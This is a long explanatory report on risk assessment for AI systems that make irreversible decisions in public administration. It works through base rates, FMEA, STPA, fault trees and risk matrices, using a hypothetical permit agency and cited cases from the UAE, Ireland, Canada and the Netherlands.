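# Risk assessment methods for AI systems making irreversible high-stakes decisions in public administration

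## What is being decided, and the terms used

Public bodies make decisions that a person may never recover from. They deport people, stop benefits that pay the rent, take children from their parents, and reject asylum applicants who say they would be killed if they went home. Some of these bodies now use AI systems for part of this work. Risk assessment means finding out, before a system goes live and while it runs, what harm it could do, how bad that harm would be and how often it would happen, so that someone can decide whether to accept the risk. Bannister and Connolly (2020), in *Administration by algorithm*, argue that every decision-making algorithm should be assessed for risk, whether or not it uses AI, because algorithms range "from the insignificant to the momentous".

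An agency can let an AI system decide alone, have it prepare the decision for an official, or not use it. In some countries the law rules out certain fully automatic decisions. *De-Risking Automated Decisions* (Caetano, Davis and colleagues, 2022), a guide from Australia's Gradient Institute, advises organisations to ask whether AI belongs in a given context before they ask how to use it there. Sometimes it does not belong, and Ireland's Courts Service said that several of its trials had not led to real use because "accuracy, completeness, or the risk was not acceptable" (*'A powerful tool'*, an Irish Examiner article on AI in the justice system).

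When a system prepares a decision for an official, it can be hard to tell which of them is deciding. The UK Home Office has a tool, Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases, that picks out migrants and recommends them for particular decisions or for enforcement. According to The Justice Gap, the campaign group Privacy International fears that officials will rubber-stamp the recommendations because accepting one is much easier than examining and rejecting it. Any tool of this type also passes over some people. If no official ever opens their files, the system alone has decided their cases, whatever the agency calls the arrangement. The agency therefore needs to ask whether the system or an official is deciding for each outcome (approve, refuse, flag, leave alone), not just once for the whole system.

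### What governments are automating in 2026

The United Arab Emirates has the boldest plan. In April 2026 its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that half of the government's sectors and services would move within two years to agentic AI "for autonomous execution and decision-making", according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*. Agentic AI systems plan the steps towards a goal and carry them out without needing approval for each one. Varghese, in *Agentic AI is coming to UAE government services*, describes a visa renewal in which the agent would check eligibility, fetch the records, flag missing documents, submit the application and process the payment. Someone can lose the right to stay at the eligibility check, yet it is listed among the clerical steps. Ministers will also be held accountable for how fast they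 adopt these systems. Ramos and Stojmenova Duh, a former UNESCO official and a former Slovenian minister, call the plan reckless and speed of adoption "a vendor's metric".

In May the Cabinet approved a first list of services for citizens, residents, businesses and the general public, according to Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework*. On 25 November it approved the strategy itself, along with FedAI, a shared platform on which federal bodies will build and run their agents. The target is now worded a little more softly, as "models supported by Agentic AI" across 50% of operations, services and procedures, according to the state news agency WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026). That could mean officials using AI as an assistant. In Computer Weekly's *UAE targets agentic AI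 to power half of government operations*, Mohamed Roushdy, chief information officer at Reem Finance, considers 50% achievable if AI-assisted services count, but sees fully autonomous decisions in complex areas as still constrained. However, The National's *Sheikh Hamdan oversees expansion of government AI ecosystem as 17 partners join* (2026) still describes FedAI as managing government processes "with little human intervention".

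Residents will encounter the plan through Mira, an assistant due to be introduced in phases from March 2027. It will handle residency renewals for family members, though some procedures may still need the government body to step in, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE's AI agent Mira can carry out govt services for you* (2026). The phrase "supported by" leaves open what matters most to an applicant, which is whether an agent may refuse a renewal with no official involved.

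Other governments sound more cautious. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada concedes in its *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* that AI "lacks nuanced understanding and ethical judgment". Ireland's justice department told The Irish Times (2025) that its immigration chatbot was low-risk and that it was not considering high-risk systems. But in September 2026 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties warned of "a real risk of harm" from the department's use of AI in managing applicants' immigration status (McNally, 2026, *Department of Justice criticised for using AI to manage immigration status*).

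### Annulled in law, repaired in life

A decision is irreversible if later correction cannot undo its main harm to the person and compensation cannot make up for that harm, even if a court can annul the decision, as courts usually can. In Ireland, human officials decide asylum cases, and The Irish Times' *Legal challenges by asylum seekers triple in three years* (2026) reports 175 judicial reviews against those decisions in 2025, up from 57 in 2023. Of 275 cases that ended over three years, 122 were settled, applicants won six outright, the minister successfully defended nine, and almost all the rest were withdrawn or struck out. A legal challenge can restore the applicant's legal position, but the applicant has meanwhile been living with the refusal.

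Ramos and Stojmenova Duh imagine a migrant worker who loses his residency because an AI system cannot parse his employer's filings. If a court quashes the decision eight months later, and he is still in the country and his employer has kept the job open, he can return to work after eight bad months. If the state has already removed him to a place where he was in danger, he may be dead by the time the court rules.

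Wrongly cutting benefits can cause harm that the agency cannot repair by paying arrears. Ramos and Stojmenova Duh also recount how Arkansas and Idaho replaced nurses with algorithms in assessing home care, and how disabled people lost 20 to 50% of their care overnight. Courts eventually stopped the systems, but by then some patients had suffered medical complications that proper support would have prevented.

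In child protection a judge can send a child home from care, but not return the years spent there. (More than 2,000 children went into state care in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which began with false accusations of fraud.)

Irreversibility comes in degrees, then, and the degree depends on how soon someone notices the mistake.

| After correction | Immigration | Benefits | Child protection |
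|---|---|---|---|
| The person is back where they were | Agency withdraws the refusal before the old permit expires | Payment resumes before the rent falls due | Agency closes the file before anyone acts on it |
| Money covers the loss | A few weeks' lost wages | Arrears and late fees | Legal costs |
| Part of the loss stays | Job gone, years apart from family | Home lost, health damaged | Years in care |
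| Nothing restores it | Death after removal | Death after support stops | Death of a child whom nobody flagged |

A decision counts as irreversible when its main harm belongs in the lower two rows of the table. The harm from a refusal can move to a lower row while an appeal is pending, so an assessor needs to know how long correction takes as well as whether it is possible.

The last cell of the table is a missed case, in which the condition was present but the system did not find it, so no adverse decision was made. Bannister and Connolly cite a 2017 report on the death of a child in Los Angeles. By their account, an automated system had failed to identify the child as at risk and had concentrated on poor families instead. An agency that worries only about acting wrongly against people will overlook this kind of error.

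Delay can do the same damage. In The Journal's *Government touts faster asylum decisions*, the Irish immigration solicitor Cathal Malone says that the people most likely to get protection now wait the longest, some of them for years, because the authorities fast-track nationalities with weaker prospects. Other delays are milder. Renewing an Irish residence permit took more than 17 weeks for some applicants in July 2026. TVC News' *Ireland Extends Travel Relief For Expired Residence Permits Till August 31* (2026) reports that the government responded by asking airlines to accept expired cards for the summer. That undid much of the harm with little effort, but people waiting for protection have no similar stopgap.

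This is a reason not to treat non-use as the safe default, because without the system the queue remains, and the queue also harms people. Malone would not accept speed as the cure, though, because he also argues that deciding cases in a rush, on paper and often without a lawyer, raises the risk of refusing people with genuine claims.

### Hazard, harm, severity, likelihood, risk

A Canadian case helps to distinguish these terms. The immigration department refused permanent residence to Kémy Adé, a research fellow and guest teacher, and told her that her job duties did not match the work experience she claimed. The duties it cited included wiring and assembling control circuits, which she had never listed. According to MobileSyrup, which credits earlier press reports, the department's AI program had made them up.

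A *hazard* is a state of the system or its use that can lead to harm under some conditions. In Adé's case, it was a program that could write false facts into a file, in an office that could send a refusal before anyone compared the file with the application. This hazard existed even on days when nothing went wrong. *Harm* is damage to a person's life, health, liberty, family, home or livelihood. For Adé, it was losing the chance to settle. *Severity* is how bad the harm is, judged by its depth, the number of people affected and whether repair is possible. *Likelihood* is how probable the harm is over a stated unit, such as one decision or one year. Adé's case alone does not show the likelihood, because a single known error is not enough to estimate a rate.

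*Risk* combines likelihood and severity. Bannister and Connolly trace the idea to a 1967 paper by Cunningham, who split risk into uncertainty and consequences. Caetano and colleagues use the word for exposure to a potential harm or loss, and compare risks by expected loss, which is the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability. This definition is workable, but it makes a certain loss of one home equal to a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing a thousand homes. It also requires a number for harms that money cannot repair. Caetano and colleagues warn that the practice of quantifying AI risk is immature, and that organisations have incentives to guess low wherever they have discretion.

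A *wrongful adverse decision* is a decision against a person who met the conditions. In a system that looks for ineligible people, this is a false positive, and an ineligible person the system misses is a false negative. Wrongful decisions are hard to count. In October 2026 Ireland's High Court had before it the cases of 40 Palestinian students whom the justice minister had refused visas, though nothing suggests that AI was involved. According to The Irish Times' *‘Error rate’ in Palestinian visa refusals may point to significant number* (2026), the court heard that an "error rate" in such refusals might point to many wrongful ones. The minister's lawyers replied that the recent reversals rested on new documents. Both could be right, because a student may have qualified all along without having the papers to prove it. The reversals are therefore evidence about the error rate but not a measure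 of it.

The *base rate* is the share of all cases in which the condition being checked for is truly present. It can determine whether a system is fit to refuse anyone.

### The permit example

A hypothetical agency handles 50,000 permit renewals a year, and 2% of the applicants are ineligible. The agency's system performs well, refusing 95% of the ineligible applicants and wrongly refusing only 2% of the eligible ones.

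| | Refused | Approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly ineligible | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Truly eligible | 980 | 48,020 | 49,000 |
| Total | 1,930 | 48,070 | 50,000 |

The system decides 48,970 of 50,000 cases correctly (97.9%). But 980 of its 1,930 refusals (51%) are wrong because the person met the conditions.

Nothing has gone wrong in the arithmetic. Eligible people outnumber ineligible ones by 49 to 1, so a small error rate among them yields as many refusals as a high success rate among the others. In general, if *b* is the base rate, *s* the share of ineligible applicants whom the system refuses and *f* the share of eligible applicants whom it refuses, the wrongful share of refusals is

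(1 − *b*)*f* / [(1 − *b*)*f* + *bs*].

With *b* = 0.02, *s* = 0.95 and *f* = 0.02, the wrongful share is 0.0196 / 0.0386, or 51%. If the base rate rises to 10% and the system stays the same, the wrongful share falls to 16%.

Overall accuracy is nearly useless here. An agency that approved every applicant without review would be right in 98.0% of cases, slightly more often than the system, but it would miss all 1,000 ineligible applicants, while the system misses 50. Which of them does less harm depends on how bad a wrongful refusal is compared with a missed case, and accuracy doesn't measure that.

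### Per decision or per year

Suppose that one renewal in 10,000 (0.01%) ends with the agency removing someone who was entitled to stay in the country. At 50,000 renewals a year, the agency should expect five such removals annually. If *p* is the chance per decision and *N* the number of decisions, the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, which is 99.3% for one year. If *p* were ten times smaller, the chance would drop to 39% for one year but would be 99.3% over ten years. A wrongful removal can therefore be very unlikely in any one decision and practically certain over years of operation, so an assessment needs to state which unit its probability refers to.

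The formula assumes that errors occur independently, but software errors often do not. Ramos and Stojmenova Duh write that a caseworker's mistake hurts one person, while an AI agent's can affect thousands before anyone notices. The agency's five scattered removals a year have the same expected number of victims as a hidden fault that has a 1% chance of surfacing in any year and would then hit 500 people at once. But if an assessor considers only the probability of any harm this year, the scattered errors appear nearly certain to cause harm and the hidden fault appears unlikely to.

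For applicants, risk can also be measured per person over several years, because they apply repeatedly. An eligible person who renews every year for ten years, with an independent 2% chance of wrongful refusal each time, has an 18% chance of being wrongly refused at least once. If the cause of the error persists, as with the worker whose employer's filings the system cannot read, the yearly chances are not independent, and the system will refuse the same people year after year.

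### The order of work

An assessor starts by identifying hazards, such as unreadable filings, invented job duties, or an overloaded official who can simply click "accept". The assessor then rates each hazard for likelihood and severity, often with a risk matrix, a table that gives a rating for each combination of likelihood band and severity band. The probabilities are hard to estimate because wrongful refusals tend to go unnoticed. Bannister and Connolly give the example of hiring software. If it picks a poor candidate, the employer may find out, but if it rejects an outstanding one, the system will never receive that information. The wrongful removal of a permit holder is similarly hard to detect.

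Last, the assessor compares the estimates with a decision threshold, the probability of ineligibility above which the agency allows a refusal. The threshold depends on how harmful a wrongful refusal is compared with a missed case. In the permit example, applicants the system proposes to refuse have, on average, a 49% probability of being ineligible. An agency with a 90% threshold therefore cannot let this system refuse applications alone. It could still let the system approve applications, accept the 50 missed cases, and send all 1,930 proposed refusals to officials, which is called referral. The officials would receive about eight files per working day and would have to identify the roughly half that belong to people who should keep their permits.

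## Hazard analysis tried on public-sector and AI systems

The permit system wrongly refuses 980 eligible people a year, but that figure doesn't show what happens to them. Some will phone and have their permits back within a week. A few could be flown out of the country before anyone opens their file. To find out how a refusal can lead to that outcome, an assessor carries out a hazard analysis, a structured search for ways a system and the people around it can cause harm. Engineers developed the main methods for aircraft, power stations and chemical plants. Researchers have begun trying them on AI systems and, in a few cases, on benefits offices.

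### Failure mode and effects analysis

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) examines a system part by part. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) describes the method in seven steps and mentions its use on the space shuttle and in American nuclear power plants.

The analyst lists what each part of the system has to do and the ways it could go wrong, called failure modes. For each failure mode, the analyst describes the effect, looks for the cause and considers how anyone would notice the failure. The analyst then scores, from 1 to 10, the effect's *severity*, the cause's likelihood of *occurrence* and the failure's *detection*. Multiplying the three scores gives the *risk priority number*, which ranges from 1 to 1,000. The team then proposes remedies, starting with the failure modes that have the highest numbers.

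A failure that is hard to notice has to get a high detection score, or the multiplication makes no sense. (Rismani and colleagues describe the scale the other way round, with 10 for the failures that people are most likely to detect, which would push the hidden ones to the bottom of the list.)

Here is part of an FMEA for the permit agency, with invented scores. In this example, the agency lets the system refuse applications on its own, and a removal unit acts on refusals once the appeal period has ended.

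| Function | Failure mode | Effect | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the documents | Misreads an employer's filing | Eligible applicant loses the permit until an appeal succeeds | 7 | 5 | 4 | 140 |
| Give reasons | Adds a job duty the applicant never claimed | Refusal on false grounds | 7 | 3 | 6 | 126 |
| Issue the card | Card arrives two weeks late | Applicant postpones a trip | 4 | 10 | 3 | 120 |
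| Register appeals | Overlooks an appeal | Removal unit deports the applicant while the appeal is pending | 10 | 2 | 6 | 120 |

The exercise requires the team to examine every function, including routine ones such as registering appeals, and to name a cause for each failure. The failure in the bottom row would never appear in the system's error rate, because the refusal itself may have been correct.

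### How the risk priority number hides an irreversible harm

The late card scores 4 × 10 × 3 and the overlooked appeal 10 × 2 × 6. Both come to 120, so a team that works through the list in order of score has no reason to deal with the deportation before the postponed trip. Of the 1,000 possible combinations of scores, 24 give exactly 120, and their severity scores range from 2 to 10.

Part of the problem is that the severity scale stops at 10. Scores of 10 and 4 make deportation during an appeal two and a half times as bad as a late card, which nobody on the team believes. The scores are only ranks, like the bands of a risk matrix, but multiplying them treats them as quantities. Multiplying also lets the other two scores offset a high severity score. A fatal failure that nobody would ever notice, but that the team thinks is very rare, scores 10 × 1 × 10 = 100, which is below the score for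 late cards.

The detection score also misleads when the harm is irreversible, because it doesn't record whether staff detect a mistake before or after the harm occurs. Suppose the agency starts comparing its list of removals with its list of appeals every Friday. Staff will notice overlooked appeals much more easily, so the detection score falls from 6 to 3 and the risk priority number from 120 to 60. But the Friday check doesn't help someone the agency deported on Tuesday.

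An agency can avoid much of this by setting aside every failure mode with a severity of 9 or 10 before calculating any risk priority numbers, and requiring a remedy for each, whatever its other scores. It can then rank the rest by risk priority number.

### STPA

Unlike an FMEA, which considers only failures, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) also covers harm that arises while every part works as its designers intended. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) treats safety as a control problem, in which a person or program gives orders, gets information back, and has to keep the system out of dangerous states. The analyst never scores likelihood.

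The analysis begins with the losses that people want to prevent. For the permit agency, these include the removal of someone entitled to stay, the loss of a job or a home, and an ineligible person keeping a permit. It then identifies hazards, one of which is a refusal becoming final without the applicant knowing about it. Reversing this hazard gives the safety constraint that no refusal may become final until the applicant knows about it.

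The analyst then draws who controls whom. A diagram is usual, but a table will do for a small case.

| Controller | Orders it gives | Information it gets back |
|---|---|---|
| Agency management | Sets refusal rules and deadlines for the system | Monthly counts of decisions |
| Permit system | Requests documents, refuses, starts the appeal period, passes files to the removal unit | Replies from applicants |
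| Removal unit | Detains and removes people | The status field in the permit file |
| Appeals tribunal | Suspends or annuls refusals | Appeals that applicants lodge |

The analyst then considers how each order could be unsafe. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) lists four ways: the controller may fail to give the order, give it when it causes a hazard, give it at the wrong time or in the wrong sequence, or keep it in force for too long or too short a time. For example, one order passes a refused file to the removal unit. If the system never gives it, someone with no right to stay remains in the country. If the system gives it for a person who met the conditions, the unit may deport someone entitled to stay. The system may also give the order before the applicant has had a real chance to appeal, or leave it standing after the tribunal has suspended the refusal.

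Last, the analyst writes loss scenarios, which explain how each unsafe order could come about. In teaching slides on the method, Thomas (2020) lists human confusion, flawed assumptions, missing design requirements and interactions between systems among the causes of hazardous scenarios.

### The undelivered notice

In one such scenario, an applicant who meets every condition for renewal moves house on 10 January and registers her new address with the city the same week. The city sends address changes to the permit agency twice a year, in June and December.

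On 1 February the permit system finds that her file lacks a payslip and sends a request for it to her old address. She has 30 days to reply. No reply arrives, so on 3 March the system refuses the renewal, as the rule requires, and posts the notice to the same address. The 28-day appeal period ends on 31 March. The next morning the system passes her file to the removal unit, whose staff see the status "refused, no reply, no appeal".

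Every person and machine did what they were supposed to do, although one could call the old address a fault. The system applied a lawful rule correctly, the post office delivered both letters to the address on the envelope, the calendar counted the days properly, and the city sent its data on schedule. An accuracy test on past files would probably count the refusal as correct, because the payslip is missing.

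The control table shows that the system receives replies from applicants but cannot tell an applicant who ignored the letter from one who never saw it. In STPA's terms, its *process model*, the picture of the situation on which a controller acts, is wrong. Thomas (2024) illustrates this with a spacecraft whose computer switched off the thrusters in mid-air because vibration in the landing legs had produced a touchdown signal. According to slides from INCOSE, an association of systems engineers, engineers had started the software early to even out the load on the processor, the software requirements did not mention false signals, and the engines stopped 40 metres above the surface. Like the lander's computer, the permit system acts correctly on a false assumption, in this case that the applicant has read the notice.

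### Fault trees and HAZOP

An analyst can also draw a fault tree, which starts from one unwanted event and branches down into the conditions that would cause it. A wrongful removal happens only if the system refuses an eligible person, the person misses the appeal deadline, and nobody stops the removal. The analyst can estimate how often this will happen by assigning a probability to each branch. If 5% of the 980 people wrongly refused miss the deadline, and the agency removes 10% of those, there will be 980 × 0.05 × 0.10, or about five, wrongful removals a year.

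That multiplication assumes the branches are independent, but an outdated address causes both the refusal and the missed deadline. Suppose 50 of the 980 wrongful refusals come from outdated addresses. All 50 people will miss the deadline, and the agency will remove five of them at the same 10% rate. The other 930 add 4.65 expected removals, so the total is nearly ten, about twice the tree's estimate.

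HAZOP (hazard and operability analysis) came out of the chemical industry in the 1970s. A team works out what would happen if each step of a process departed from the design intent, usually using guide words such as "no", "late" or "other than". *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022) adapts HAZOP to machines with machine-learning components.

HAZOP can also find the undelivered notice if the team applies the guide word "no" to the step "the applicant receives the notice". But if the team has written the step as "the system sends the notice", every guide word will lead to problems with printing and postage, and the team will miss the applicant who has moved. The same is true of an FMEA. The INCOSE slides reserve the area "unsafe but not unreliable" for STPA alone, which looks too strong. STPA's advantage is that the analyst has to include the applicant,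 the city and the removal unit from the start, whereas with the other methods their inclusion depends on how someone worded the list of functions.

### Trials on Dutch public bodies

The closest application to administrative decisions is *Unsafe Social Welfare Systems* (Enbergs, Nouws and Dobbe, 2025), which used STPA to retrospectively analyse the core processes of the Dutch tax administration during the childcare benefits scandal. The paper found that several divisions could enter and change risk signals in one central database, each by its own standards, so caseworkers could not tell who had registered a signal or acted on it.

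They also found a feedback loop. The administration kept a monitoring list of people it suspected of fraud or gross negligence, who stayed on it for 4.8 years on average. Its risk models forwarded any signal about someone on the list to a caseworker, and until 2019 the administration also used data from the list to train and test those models. People on the list therefore received more scrutiny, which made it more likely that someone would find fraud, rightly or wrongly.

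The last mechanism was a misunderstanding about a checkbox labelled "1x1". A tick meant that the case needed further assessment, but staff at the national debt collection centre had been told otherwise and took it to mean verified fraud, which ruled out a personal payment plan. The permit agency's "no reply" status could be misread in a similar way, because the removal unit could easily take it as a sign that the applicant has gone into hiding.

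These are convincing accounts of how harm spread through an organisation. But Enbergs and colleagues already knew the outcome, and they took several of the main facts from a published investigation by the consultancy PwC. Their work doesn't show whether analysts with only the original plans would have spotted the feedback loop, which is a much harder test. Their two-page summary also gives no figures for how many families each mechanism harmed.

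*Understanding the Affordances and Constraints of Explainable AI in Safety-Critical Contexts* covers another retired Dutch system, a machine-learning model that helped officials in a major city detect welfare fraud. This analysis, too, lists what could have happened. It identifies five types of hazard that could have followed from introducing the model and considers for each whether explaining the model's outputs would have helped.

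Delfos, Zuiderwijk and colleagues (2024), in *Integral system safety for machine learning in the public sector*, studied which risks professionals identify without being given a method. They interviewed twelve people, including data scientists, managers and staff of supervisory agencies, from ten Dutch public organisations, asking broad questions about the risks of machine learning and ways to reduce them. Two coders sorted the answers using a scheme based on system safety, the engineering tradition STPA belongs to, and produced 328 coded quotations.

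The interviewees talked about complicated organisations, weak safety culture, lack of knowledge, poor data and algorithms, and systems too complex for anyone to oversee. In one case, which resembles the undelivered notice, a citizen kept suffering from wrong decisions until everyone involved met and discovered that the organisation receiving the data interpreted it differently from the one that had issued it. Some interviewees also distrusted checklists because they believed people stop thinking once they have boxes to tick.

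Four things expected in system safety were missing or barely present. The interviewees did not state explicit safety goals and constraints. They knew that organisational problems mattered but did not build that knowledge into the design of systems. They said little about who should control whom, and they did not mention that systems tend to drift towards higher risk over time.

These gaps are easy to overstate, because people who answer a broad question about risks may well recognise drift when somebody brings it up. The coding scheme also came from the theory, so it is not surprising that the answers fitted the theory. Delfos and colleagues accept that their reasoning cannot show that system safety is the best or only way of looking at these systems, and they did not test STPA itself.

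Their framework is still useful, particularly on appeals. Some interviewees described citizens as controllers of the system, who can step in when something goes wrong. Delfos and colleagues call this unrealistic at present, because a controller must know the goal, have the means to act, understand how the system works and be able to observe its state. The applicant who has moved house has a right of appeal and perhaps a good lawyer, but she cannot use them because she does not know she has been refused.

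### Trials on other AI systems

In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) tried STPA on a program that warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies, a program that doses insulin for people with diabetes, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. The lead author did all three analyses and her co-authors reviewed them. Her access varied widely, from one preliminary meeting with the developers and a published article for the sepsis program to eight interviews and a workshop with 15 participants for the image generators.

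The search for unsafe orders carried over to AI almost unchanged. Drawing the nine control diagrams took more thought because an AI system's place in the hierarchy can vary. If a hospital requires doctors to use the sepsis alert, the alert constrains them, even though on paper they make the final decision. Similarly, if a permit agency made officials justify in writing each decision to overrule the system when it proposed refusing a permit, an accurate diagram would put the system above the officials.

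The trial also found a type of scenario that an analyst of older machinery would seldom consider, in which developers retrain a model or people put it to new uses, and the safeguards no longer match what the system does. An agency therefore has to repeat the analysis when the system or its use changes. Rismani and colleagues warn that their list of loss scenario types is not exhaustive, and none of the three systems they studied makes administrative decisions.

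In a trial done entirely on paper, Mylius applied STPA to a published sketch of a safety argument for an AI agent working inside an AI company. He found technical, human and organisational causes of harm that the argument would need to address. The sketch was not meant to be complete, so finding gaps in it is weak evidence for the method. Mylius does not claim that only STPA could have found them.

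He also answers the objection that STPA costs too much, citing a pilot at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months. They found defects whose discovery in advance "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". This is encouraging on cost, since most ministries could spare two people part-time. The pilot is weaker evidence that STPA prevents incidents, because one of the two people who published it also co-wrote the *STPA Handbook*, and it is easier to see which defect mattered once the incident has happened.

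In the summer of 2022, Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 people who manage the social and ethical risks of machine learning at six companies. They explained each method in about five minutes, using a car tyre as the example for FMEA and a new surgical technique for STPA, and then discussed it for ten. The interviewees valued the structure of both methods, but thought that FMEA covered too little of the setting in which people use a system, and that STPA would require more training and more cooperation between teams. They also worried about scoring likelihood. One said of future risks that "you don't know if it's 10% likely, 90% likely".

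These are first impressions, since nobody in the study analysed a real system with either method and there was no time to discuss STPA's loss scenarios properly. The researchers also deliberately left out people who work in government. An earlier study they cite, with eight interviewees, reached the more negative conclusion that existing hazard analysis tools cannot readily support machine-learning systems.

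None of these trials had two teams analyse the same system separately, or compared STPA with FMEA on the same case. Using two teams would be worthwhile because it would give a rough estimate of how much an analysis misses. Suppose two teams each find 20 scenarios for the permit agency, and 10 of them are the same. If the teams worked independently and every scenario was equally easy to find, each team found about half of the total. There would then be about 40 scenarios, of which the teams together found 30 and missed 10. In practice, obscure scenarios are hard for everyone to find, so the number missed is probably higher. Completeness remains an open problem for STPA's own developers. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a more formal way of writing scenarios, partly to help newcomers who may get stuck and partly to help reviewers find gaps.

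### Designing a hazard out

An agency cannot tell from a list of scenarios without frequencies whether its system is safe enough. Defenders of system safety reply that the agency often does not need the frequencies. Delfos and colleagues adopt Leveson's view that probabilistic risk analysis leaves out whatever is hard to quantify, and that fixing such factors should come before measuring them. They give the example of a lock that stops a passenger train from moving while a door is open, which its designers could build without knowing how many passengers would otherwise fall out.

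The permit agency can build a lock of the same type. The system may not start the appeal period until it has proof that the notice reached the applicant. If there is no proof after two weeks, it stops and refers the file to an official, who checks the city register or makes a phone call. This fits the Australian government's guidance on AI in public bodies, where *Statement 11* lists logging faults and disengaging safely among the features agencies should design into a system. If one in ten of the 1,930 refusals lacked proof of delivery, officials would receive 193 extra files a year, fewer than one per working day. That workload is small enough for the agency to install the lock without first finding out how many applicants have moved.

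The reply is a good one for hazards like this, where the remedy takes little work and does little harm. It gets weaker as the remedy takes more work. If half of all notices lacked proof of delivery, the extra work would delay other applicants, and the agency would want to know how many wrongful removals that work prevented. The lock also gives ineligible people a reason not to answer the door, so somebody has to decide when the agency has tried hard enough to reach them. Mylius argues that expert judgement may be the best available method where data are sparse and the possible harm is severe. But an agency that handles 50,000 renewals a year could count returned letters and changed addresses.

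Locks also become less effective over time. Delfos and colleagues point out that when no accidents happen, people forget why a constraint exists and start to work around it. A manager with a backlog might decide that a certificate of posting is enough proof, which would open the lock again without any change to the software. The agency therefore has to keep checking what its staff accept as proof.

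Practical constraints cannot eliminate some hazards. A system that reads thousands of employers' filings will misread some of them, and the only constraint certain to stop it from refusing eligible people is to stop it from refusing anyone. An agency unwilling to do that has to estimate how often the system will misread filings and decide how much harm to accept.

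## What can be proved about risk matrices

Once an agency has listed its hazards, it has to decide which to deal with first and whether any is bad enough to stop the project. The usual tool is a risk matrix. According to *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021), people praise matrices as the tool of choice when they have little or no data, which is the position of an agency about to launch a new AI system. Matrices are so simple that a good deal about them can be proved mathematically, without experiments.

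### The Australian matrix

This matrix comes from the Australian Digital Transformation Agency's *Risk assessment for use of AI*:

| Likelihood | Insignificant | Minor | Moderate | Major | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain (91% or more) | Medium | Medium | High | High | High |
| Likely (61 to 90%) | Medium | Medium | Medium | High | High |
| Possible (31 to 60%) | Low | Medium | Medium | High | High |
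| Unlikely (5 to 30%) | Low | Low | Medium | Medium | High |
| Rare (under 5%) | Low | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |

An assessor picks a row and a column for each hazard and reads off the rating. A rare, severe harm and an almost certain, insignificant one both get a medium rating. At the permit agency, a software fault that might one day get hundreds of people deported could have the same rating as a web page that loads slowly every Monday.

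The percentages in the rows come from the Digital Transformation Agency's *Risk consequence rating advice*, which describes severity only in words. The advice applies them to "the foreseeable future" but does not set a fixed period or specify whether they cover one decision or all of them. Wrongful removal in the permit example has a probability of 0.01% per decision and 99.3% per year, so it belongs in the bottom row if rated per decision and in the top row if rated per year.

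Official likelihood bands also differ. In the Digital Transformation Agency's *Risk matrix*, which a review team drew up for its own review, rare means under 1% and unlikely means under 20%. A 3% chance of the worst harm is therefore unlikely and rated high in this matrix, but rare and rated medium in the other.

These cells also appeared in the pilot version of Australia's AI assessment form. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Guidance for the artificial intelligence impact assessment tool* (2025), which accompanies the current version, keeps the method but refers assessors to the tool for the matrix, so it doesn't show whether any cells have changed.

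The Digital Transformation Agency has made the procedure around the matrix stricter. In the pilot, its *Threshold assessment* let assessors count planned safeguards before choosing a rating. Its *Inherent risk assessment* now has them rate the risk before any new safeguards, choose the higher rating when in doubt, and give the whole project the highest rating that any single risk received.

The severity column is hard to choose. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Risk consequence guidance table* defines severe harm to people as "widespread, profound harm" across broad segments of the public. Wrongly deporting one permit holder is not widespread harm, so an assessor might rate it as major, which covers "potentially lasting damage", or lower. The pilot had a separate row for AI that influences decisions, where danger to lives counted as severe, but the current table has no such row.

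### Cox's three conditions

Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, worked out what a matrix must look like for its ratings to agree with expected harm (probability multiplied by severity). His minimum requirement, *weak consistency*, is that every hazard in a high cell must have greater expected harm than every hazard in a low cell. Medium cells are exempt. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains the requirement and the proofs.

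It follows that a high cell can't share an edge with a low one. If two hazards are very close together on opposite sides of the edge, their expected harms are almost equal. The hazard in the low cell can then become slightly more likely or severe without leaving the cell, and that is enough to give it the greater expected harm.

A high cell can't be in the bottom row either, provided that the bottom left cell is low. The bottom row includes hazards with a probability close to zero. Even if such a hazard is very severe, its expected harm is close to zero, which is less than that of many hazards in the bottom left cell. Likewise, the leftmost column can't contain a high cell, because it includes hazards with a severity close to zero.

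Cox adds two more conditions. *Betweenness* means that a small increase in likelihood and severity must not move a hazard straight from low to high. *Consistent colouring* means that hazards with equal expected harm should get the same rating. No grid can achieve this completely, because lines of equal expected harm curve downwards across the table, while the borders between cells are horizontal or vertical. Cox therefore requires it only for the high and low ratings.

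A matrix that meets all three conditions must have low ratings throughout the bottom row and the leftmost column, and no high ratings in the row or column next to them. Roughly, the curves of equal expected harm that pass through the low corner cell also run along the whole bottom row without ever meeting a high cell, so those cells belong with the corner. A high cell in the next row up would then touch a low one. For a three-by-three matrix with three ratings, only one arrangement survives:

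| Likelihood | Slight harm | Moderate harm | Grave harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Medium | High |
| Middling | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Small | Low | Low | Low |

The Australian matrix has two medium cells in its bottom row and two in its leftmost column, so it can't meet all three conditions. It avoids the obvious errors, since no high cell touches a low one, but it may fail weak consistency, depending on how severity is measured. If severity ran from 0 to 100 in five equal bands, the matrix would rate a 30% chance of a harm of 39 (expected harm 11.7) as low and a 5% chance of a harm of 81 (expected harm about 4) as high.

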